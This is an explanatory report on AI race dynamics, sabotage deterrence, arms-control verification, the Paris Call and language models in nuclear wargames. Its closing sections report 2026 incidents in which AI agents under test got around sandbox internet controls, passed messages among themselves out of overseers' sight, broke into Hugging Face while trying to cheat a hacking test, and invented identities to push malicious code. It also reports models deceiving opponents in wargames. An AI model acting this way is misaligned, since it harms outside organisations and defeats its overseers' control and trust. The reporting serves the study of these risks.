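The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted rated a strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI as the most important project. Even with perfect protection against theft, competition itself would still be a danger, because when two projects are close and each fears finishing second, both may take fewer precautions than either would take alone.

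### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

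A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model is easiest to follow with two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins, and the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success. The follower therefore holds back as long as

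s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, the same formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.4 without being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. At that level the follower gains nothing by overtaking, because it would have to cut its safety to 0.2 for a payoff of 0.2, the same as it gets by holding back (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose safety of 0.5, the follower would overtake, since that would give it almost 0.3 and holding back only 0.25. With enmity of 0.25 and the same lead, the leader can raise its safety to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent.

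Doubling the lead to 0.4 would have reduced the chance of disaster as much as halving the enmity. Much of the debate over strategy is about which of these is easier, and whether pursuing one undermines the other. If a government raised its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 by methods that also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance of disaster would still be 60 percent.

### When knowing more makes things worse

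Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result comes from comparing teams that know everyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know nobody's, not even their own. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability decides the race and cutting corners on safety helps little. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for μ = 2 and the highest enmity, e = 1.

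| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands in the race has to pick one level of safety for every position it might be in, and with only two teams, a small cut in safety is unlikely to change who wins. But if a team can see a rival just behind it, it knows that the cut will matter.

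Ignorance is always safest in the model, but either of the other two cases can be the more dangerous. If μ and e are both 0.5, two teams that know only their own capabilities face a 78 percent chance of disaster, compared with 67 percent for two that know everything.

Sarah Kreps's argument that a faster and more open race could be safer concerns a different danger, so it does not necessarily contradict this result. Kreps fears that governments will misjudge each other and go to war, while the teams in the model cannot attack anyone. By publishing its progress, a government might calm a nervous rival but also reveal how close the race is, which could tempt both sides to skip tests.

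### What the model assumes

In the model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Miles Brundage gives some evidence for such a trade-off in the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues. In 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others relaxed theirs. Companies typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release. Yet OpenAI had recently had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

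Some precautions slow development only a little, however, and a few help a company compete. Customers will pay more for a system that follows instructions, and good security keeps rivals from copying it. The more precautions like these there are, the more the model overestimates the danger.

It also assumes that the race ends at a single moment, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. A government that believes in the prize but doubts the danger will cut corners on safety even with a comfortable lead. Nobody has measured e for Washington and Beijing, so the 60 percent figure illustrates how the quantities interact and is not a forecast.

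Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. They also suggest merging projects, because having fewer competitors usually reduces the danger.

### Later models

Investment in safety can raise the overall risk, according to a model that Stafford and colleagues published in 2022. Competitors may use a safer technology less carefully, as some drivers with better brakes go faster. Suppose a moderate pace carries a 20 percent chance of disaster and a full sprint 60 percent, and two rivals will accept a risk of up to 30 percent. They keep to the moderate pace. If a new technique then halves both risks, to 10 and 30 percent, the rivals sprint, and the danger rises from 20 to 30 percent. The technique would have reduced the danger if they had kept to the moderate pace, so the result supports combining safety research with limits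 on speed.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would gain from cooperating, which gives the most economic growth, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so they end up sabotaging each other.

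For example, suppose each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each side does better by sabotaging, whether the other cooperates (4 rather than 3) or sabotages (1 rather than 0), so both sabotage and each gets 1.

Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The effect of repetition is unexpected, because repetition usually helps cooperation in textbook games, where a player who cheats in one round can expect punishment in a later one. A likely explanation is that a big enough win in one round leaves the loser unable to punish anyone in the next.

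Root's last version adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that does not do what its makers intended. These shared dangers can create conditions for cooperation. In the invented example, suppose that any sabotage lowers each side's payoff by a further 2 because of shared risk. A lone saboteur now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. But if one side sabotages, the other still does better by sabotaging too (−1 rather than −2), so two governments that both prefer cooperation could fail to reach it because neither trusts the other.

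### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect rivals to resort to sabotage, but they hope the threat of it will keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. When a state tries to be the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals expect to suffer whether or not it keeps control of the AI. If it does, it could dominate them, and if it doesn't, the AI could threaten everyone.

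The rivals of a state developing advanced AI have reason to disable its project before it succeeds. They could begin with covert operations to sabotage model training and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. The state can foresee this, and if it expects the project to fail, it has no reason to attempt it.

The threat of sabotage deters a state only if its rivals can see how far its AI project has got, can stop it, and share the state's understanding of what would trigger sabotage. If each condition independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, all three would hold only about half the time. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might well accept those odds. Nuclear deterrence can tolerate more doubt because even a small chance of losing several cities outweighs almost any gain. A state that loses a training run loses money and time, but it can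 try again.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI, Michael Mazarr doubts that the conditions for deterrence hold. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to act.

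Mazarr's strongest objection is that the threat of sabotage could speed up the race. A state that feared an attack would have a reason to develop superintelligence sooner, because it could then use it to block the attack. Each side would watch the other for signs of acceleration, and false alarms would be likely. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had warned in an earlier essay of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

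Mazarr also argues that the comparison with the Cold War is flawed. The threat of retaliation made a nuclear first strike pointless, but MAIM depends entirely on the threat to strike first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers the point about hundreds of targets. Covert sabotage of one training run needs neither missiles nor a list of every data centre. It might never become public, and it would be less likely to start a war. But sabotage only delays a project, so the saboteur would have to succeed repeatedly.

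Hendrycks and colleagues can also reply that they are describing what states will do anyway. They think no superpower would accept a large disadvantage in AI, so governments should prepare for sabotage even if they dislike the idea. Mazarr sees little sign so far that either government thinks this way. Most reports on Chinese official opinion describe a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

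A state could make the threat more credible by leaving its own data centres open to attack, so that a rival feels able to stop a dangerous project and has less reason to panic. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, discusses this option in the Kreps and colleagues collection, citing *Superintelligence Strategy*. He says it would be hard to do in the United States, where the AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies. Threatening to retaliate in kind might also fail to deter a state that is losing the race, because it might gladly sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the leader's better ones.

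The lack of an agreed trigger seems the hardest problem to fix. If AI improves in many small steps, no single step seems to justify a war, so a state can keep taking them. Two governments could agree in advance on which step is too far and how each would know that the other had taken it. Such an agreement would make MAIM much more stable, but it would already amount to most of an arms-control treaty.

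### Does it matter who gets there first?

MAIM and the race models both depend on how bad it is to come second. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, e is high if second place means subjugation and low if it means buying the technology a year later. RAND lists a sudden first-mover advantage among its five security problems, but several RAND essayists doubt that such an advantage would exist.

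Some worry that a leader in AI could gain a large advantage by using its AI to build better AI. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), even a small lead could then grow rapidly, and the leader could interfere with its rivals' projects while building an economic lead and then a military one. Chips and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude, so this process might go very far before it slowed.

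RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* sets out two views of whether the economic gains from an early lead in AGI would last. In one view, rivals invest, imitate and move resources, so the advantage wears away, as it usually has with earlier technologies. In the other, AGI could let the leader entrench itself and permanently restrict its rivals' ability to compete. RAND observes that both sides often rely on intuition because they lack a common framework for telling temporary gains from self-reinforcing ones.

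Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important milestones too close together for any of them to reshape the world before the others catch up. They add that a leader would hesitate to gamble on its lead because it would be unsure how large the lead was or how long it would last. Mazarr argues that a rival would seldom be behind in everything at once, because AI might become superhuman at programming well before it is much use in biology or strategy, and because discoveries take years to test and manufacture.

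Fearon accepts for the sake of argument that one country gains an enormous lead, and asks what that country could do with it. His example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States, 2 percent of China's and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now it can deter an invasion by itself. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and skill decide the result. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the richer side may lose if it cares less about what is at stake.

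Fearon argues that even a perfect missile defence might not change this, because nuclear bombs don't have to arrive by missile. A threatened state could smuggle small ones into its enemy's territory in advance, as traffickers do with drugs.

Fearon's argument is convincing about the conquest of nuclear-armed states, but it does not cover the whole dispute. Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Fearon also grants that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear weapons would not protect a country from slowly losing its industries to a rival with far better AI, either. A first mover could therefore gain a great deal without threatening to invade the United States or China.

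Different forecasts explain some of the disagreement. In 2025 Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and Vaynman and Volpe assumed five to ten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Slow change gives a rival time to copy the leader and protect its own weapons. Progress in 2026 has made Kreps's estimate look too long, which strengthens Brundage's case for urgency more than the case for a permanent winner.

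Leaders may act on a belief in a first-mover advantage that does not exist. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the US government has much less influence on these beliefs than companies that use such claims to attract investors. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that in a role-play about two rival AGI projects, participants' beliefs about the first-mover advantage influenced how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

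### Staying ahead, or riding it out

Those who want the United States to stay ahead can appeal to the formula Δ/e, under which a larger lead lets the leader spend more time on safety without losing. A larger lead also prevents the outcome IAPS describes from favouring a rival, and it doesn't depend on anyone's promises.

This plan depends on the leader using its lead for safety, but the leader may decide to lengthen the lead instead. The lead may also be shorter than it looks. Brundage points out that companies are far from able to stop the most capable state hackers, so by default other countries will not be far behind even if America stays in front. As the earlier calculation showed, a larger lead also makes nobody safer if enmity grows in proportion.

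In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a US strategy that does not depend on who wins the race to AGI. They are responding to the danger of an all-out race driven by the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will have an overwhelming and enduring advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however the technology develops, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards. They do not offer the strategy as a way to win the race or slow it down.

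Mueller's 2025 essay describes several ways a country can make its AI facilities more resilient. It can spread them out, duplicate them, share some with allies and avoid single points of failure. It can also pay experts to look for weaknesses as an attacker would, and improve its ability to identify who is behind a covert attack. These measures are attractive because few of them threaten other states. A second data centre, for example, makes an attack on the first less worthwhile but isn't itself a weapon.

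Measures that make AI harder to attack cost money and reduce efficiency, and private companies may refuse to pay unless someone convinces them that the threat is real. These measures also conflict with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which depends on rivals being able to disable each other's data centres. A government therefore has to choose between making its AI hard to attack and leaving it exposed to reassure its rivals.

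Mazarr proposes a similar plan, called Resilient Equilibrium, which adds formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch closely for progress and accidents abroad, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare all of society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. This preparation is central to the plan because Mazarr expects a long series of separate dangers, such as an engineered pathogen or an attack on the power grid, more than a sudden shift in power.

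If change is gradual, both plans are sensible. But if IAPS is right about how quickly a lead can grow, hardened data centres would not save a country that had fallen behind, and its leaders might abandon a promise not to attack before anything else. AGI Rideout also doesn't try to change the pace of development, so the incentive to cut corners remains.

### What governments could agree on

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, describe four scenarios. In the first, governments leave AI companies mostly alone. In the second, the United States runs a national project to reach superintelligence first. In the third, which resembles MAIM, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. In the fourth, which they prefer, governments build the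 legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use them.

Their ranking follows from their belief that superintelligence built with present methods would probably get out of control and could kill everyone. Someone who thinks this unlikely may prefer light regulation. But building the means to stop AI development is a separate decision from stopping it, so governments that disagree about the danger could still want those means, much as they might all want a hotline before a crisis.

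Brundage calls for safety and security standards, ways to check that countries and companies follow them, and incentives to take part. He suggests modelling the checks on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and its counterpart for chemical weapons. He thinks the United States and China could agree on some standards despite their rivalry. Neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI, and neither wants widely available models to help people make biological weapons. Both also want to keep terrorists and small states from stealing a frontier model, so each may gain if the other improves its security.

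Other proposals borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and got access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. An AI version might offer chips, models or a share in the profits to countries that accept limits. Brundage lists similar rewards, such as preferential access to some AI advances and early access to commercial products. His penalties range from export bans and tariffs to military action in extreme cases.

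This last penalty looks a lot like the preventive attack that an agreement should avoid. Brundage sees a critical difference, because the attacker would be responding to the violation of a known standard, whereas fear of a rival's secret progress has no clear limit. The distinction is useful only if other countries can verify the violation.

The bargain may also be harder to reach than the nuclear one, because the same AI model often has both the forbidden capability and the useful one. Fearon expects the great powers to share an interest in keeping AI-designed pathogens away from terrorists, as they came to share an interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But he thinks the benefits of open scientific access and the difficulty of monitoring will make cooperation much harder. States may also cheat. Brundage recalls that the Soviet Union blatantly violated the treaty banning biological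 weapons, though he thinks the norm behind the treaty has at least slowed the spread of these weapons to smaller states and groups.

Vaynman and Volpe want the leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, rather than limit AI itself. Its members might put a verifiable watermark in military systems or run them on distinct hardware. Governments could then see roughly what their rivals had deployed, and would have less reason to treat every commercial product as a disguised weapon. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant products, because outsiders could lose access to valuable markets, and because states could help with the cost of complying.

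The proposal needs less intrusive inspection than a treaty, but a state could still hide a military system by leaving out the marker. To detect this, other members would have to examine systems that the state claimed were civilian, which would again bring inspectors close to commercial secrets. The cartel would work best for large, visible weapons such as drones, and worst for software that breaks into networks.

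### Counting chips

Most plans for checking whether states are keeping an agreement begin with chips. Brundage explains that a few companies dominate the production of advanced chips, including Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Large data centres also need a lot of money and electricity, which makes them hard to hide. Governments can therefore estimate roughly how much computing power a rival has.

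States cannot easily tell who is using AI chips or for what. A company may rent chips in another country, and a data centre training a forbidden model may look from outside like one answering customers' questions. Brundage doubts that anyone will ever be able to tell civilian from military use by external signs alone.

Compute accounting might make agreements on AI easier to verify. A chip can perform a limited number of operations per second, so inspectors who know how many chips a country has can work out the most computing those chips could have done. The country then accounts for how it used them. Any computing it can't account for is "dark compute", which an agreement could limit. To check the country's account, inspectors might rerun a small, randomly chosen part of a declared training run and see whether they get the same result.

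Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 useful operations a second. In 100 days they can perform about 8.6 × 10^26 operations. If the country accounts for 90 percent of these, about 8.6 × 10^25 remain unexplained. That is below California's threshold for frontier models, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models were also trained with less compute than the threshold. A country that cheated might therefore be able to hide the training of a frontier model in the unexplained 10 percent.

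A limit on dark compute becomes less effective every year, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. Inspectors would need either to keep lowering the limit or to look inside the machines. Special hardware could help with the second option by confirming that a system still has agreed properties without revealing anything else about it. Exporters might also sell chips that they could switch off remotely if a buyer broke the rules. Brundage cautions that such switches need careful design to avoid unacceptable privacy and security problems. They would also be an attractive target for the sabotage that MAIM envisages.

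Chip counting also depends on who makes the chips. If China builds a separate supply chain, inspectors may have to develop different methods for each supply chain, and each side will depend less on the other. Brundage thinks counting would remain feasible as long as advanced factories are expensive enough to be conspicuous. He also notes that earlier arms-control agreements took years of research and negotiation. Governments could meanwhile try smaller steps, such as joint safety research, reciprocal visits to laboratories and advance notice of major new models.

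### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video. The Élysée published the resulting declaration that evening in *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The list of signatories to the Paris declaration was still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies and says others may join. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian list.

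*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussion. The signatories include two of the leading American developers but neither of the countries at the centre of race models.

The signatories promise to create a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Several of the more specific promises are qualified.

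| Subject | Promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Developers will support tests by qualified independent evaluators | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers will have ways to shut down models, including during training and internal use | Only for operations within their control, with no agreed trigger |
| Test results | Signatories will publish findings in a standard format | Only findings that are not sensitive |
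| Serious incidents | Signatories commit themselves to sharing information and to early warning | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels for concerns about systemic risks | Only for concerns raised on reasonable grounds |

Developers of models with downloadable weights only acknowledge that people can remove the safeguards, and that it is important to address this while preserving the benefits of open development.

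The declaration's strongest language is a commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". But national authorities will set or recognise these standards, so the strength of the commitment depends on each country's rules. The declaration contains no deadlines, no penalties and no level of capability or risk at which a developer must stop. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power.

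The shutdown promise may still be useful. A company that can halt a model during training has one of the capabilities it would need to obey a future international limit. Shared incident reports could also give governments better evidence of common dangers, and in Root's model such evidence is what makes cooperation possible. The declaration does much less about rivalry between states, since it mentions neither military uses nor chips. No signatory country agreed to let another inspect its data centres. The French and Dutch versions include verification among the areas where results are urgent, while the Canadian version omits the word.

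## AI in military decisions and AI outside human control

The Paris Call leaves out military AI, but Kenneth Payne of King's College London points out in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. He says nobody proposes to let a language model make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to take a growing part in the work around those decisions, such as selecting targets, judging how far a crisis has escalated and communicating with the other side.

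### From warning to order

Before a commander decides to use force, analysts report what the enemy is doing, and staff officers work out what it means and draw up options. AI can speed up all of this. That helps if the commander gets more time to think, but the enemy can speed up too. A government that expects an attack within minutes may feel unable to wait while people check the AI's work.

AI can also mislead a commander without making an obvious error. If it lists several military options but omits the option of sending a private message to the other side, nobody may notice. A clear, confident summary can hide disagreement among the reports it is based on.

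Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors and communications through which a state decides whether to use nuclear weapons and orders their use. Researchers give it special attention because nobody can undo a launch and leaders have little time to decide, since a missile fired from another continent arrives in about half an hour. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system gave a false warning of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

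Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real nuclear attacks are rare. A system that checks its sensors once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in a million checks would raise a false alarm about every two years. Since no nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack, every alarm to date would have been false. But an officer who has learned to trust the system on everything else may hesitate to overrule it.

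AI could also make it harder for rivals to understand each other. A state that puts its bombers on alert usually wants the other side to see this as a warning, not the start of an attack. Payne cites James Johnson's argument, in a 2023 book, that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine such signals. He also cites experiments by Michael Horowitz and colleagues, which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave people less control. If so, governments have a reason to automate decisions that most people want humans to make.

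Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A state could keep that pledge even if a language model wrote most of what its leader read. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach the people making these decisions.

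### Twenty-one invented crises

Payne had three language models lead two invented nuclear powers through a crisis. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. One state had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a larger army and a leader who took more risks. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

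On each turn, a model assessed the situation, then predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers to rank them. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally an accident made an action more escalatory than the one the model had chosen, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

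Payne could measure deception because the models' signals were separate from their actions. The models did what they had announced about 70 percent of the time. At low levels of conflict, Claude's signal matched its action in 84 percent of cases. At higher levels, in 60 to 70 percent of cases, Claude went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adapt.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme actions. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, and after only 18 percent of those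 that involved the use of nuclear weapons.

Deadlines changed the results. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Its median peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to threats of strategic attack. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, but GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one.

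The numbers are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, all six would have been in games with deadlines only about 3 percent of the time. The deadline itself may not have caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had different plots. Payne acknowledges this but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across plots to make time pressure the likelier cause. If he is right, a model tested without a deadline could seem much more restrained than it would be in an emergency.

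No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list of actions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The most conciliatory action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence.

Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to choose concessions, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is the rules of the game, under which the side that acts more forcefully gains territory in proportion to the difference, and territory largely decides who wins. A concession therefore only brings defeat closer. Real leaders can sometimes trade concessions that leave both sides better off, as in 1962, when the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own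 from Turkey.

### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, who work at the think tank CSIS and the data company Scale AI, used a much simpler test. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 short scenarios and asked them to pick a recommendation from a fixed list. About half the scenarios described a crisis, and the choices were no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The rest dealt with arms control and with building or preventing nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

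In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. These results appear to conflict with Payne's study, in which GPT-5.2, a model tested in both studies, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games.

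Part of the difference comes from what the two studies count. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. If models chose nuclear use in 2 percent of decisions, independently of one another, about 47 percent of games would include at least one nuclear strike. Differences in study design may explain the remaining gap between 47 and 95 percent. Payne's rules rewarded escalation, and his models faced an opponent that hit back, while Jensen and colleagues asked for only one piece of advice.

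The benchmark's most useful finding for a defence ministry is how often the models changed their answers. They gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

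The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. The difference may not be bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the rate for three models by up to 8 percentage points.

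A fixed list of options can also distort the answers. When the list offered only cooperation or refusal, GLM and Gemini chose refusal in about 70 percent of the arms-control answers. When the researchers reran a few questions with "none of the above" as an option, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation.

### What these games can show

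Earlier studies had found signs of escalation. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented countries. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and human national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario.

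Lamparth's study is especially valuable because it compares AI with people. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players or experts face the same decisions, so their results cannot show whether AI is more warlike than the officials it would advise. People, too, might escalate in a game that rewards escalation. The nuclear taboo, the norm that has helped prevent nuclear use since 1945, may rest partly on fear of real deaths, which neither models nor people face in a game.

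A wargame between models can reveal faults in their advice. Advice that changes when someone asks again or adds a deadline should not be relied on in a crisis, whatever the right answer is. The game is much weaker evidence of how likely a war is, because an adviser's influence depends on who reads the advice and who can object. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system an organisation plans to use, including its documents and instructions, because it may behave differently from the model alone.

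Such tests also go out of date quickly. Payne wrote in February 2026 that newer versions would soon replace the three models he tested, and companies have since released stronger ones, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The newer models would not necessarily make the same choices or better ones.

### The break-ins of 2026

Payne's models could only choose from a list. When companies test how well a model can hack, they let it run commands on a computer, normally inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from real systems. In 2026, some models reached real systems during such tests.

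The largest known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models got around controls on internet access in July and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used this message board.

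The test's difficulty contributed to this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not.

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched records of 141,006 of its test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. All four happened in tests built by Irregular, the security company whose staff helped write *AI Security Priorities*. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

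Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a further case from its own tests in its *Incident Report* (2026). The institute had deliberately given agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

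| Tester | How models reached the internet | First action against outsiders, in the tester's account | When the tester found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They got around the controls | 9 July | 19 July |
| Anthropic | A mistake left access open | January, in the oldest of four cases | August, for that case |
| AISI | The institute allowed it | 25 July | 28 July |

The victims did not always know either. Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. It then notified Hugging Face and announced its role the next day. Anthropic told Irregular and the first three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached at first had noticed nothing. The British institute told GitHub, the site where most of the activity took place. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that the institute also briefed authorities, including the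 National Cyber Security Centre, on the day of the discovery.

These may be only the most visible cases. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### How the companies judged their models

OpenAI said that its agents had acted against the goals of their tasks and called the incident a "warning shot". It also blamed its own procedures. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

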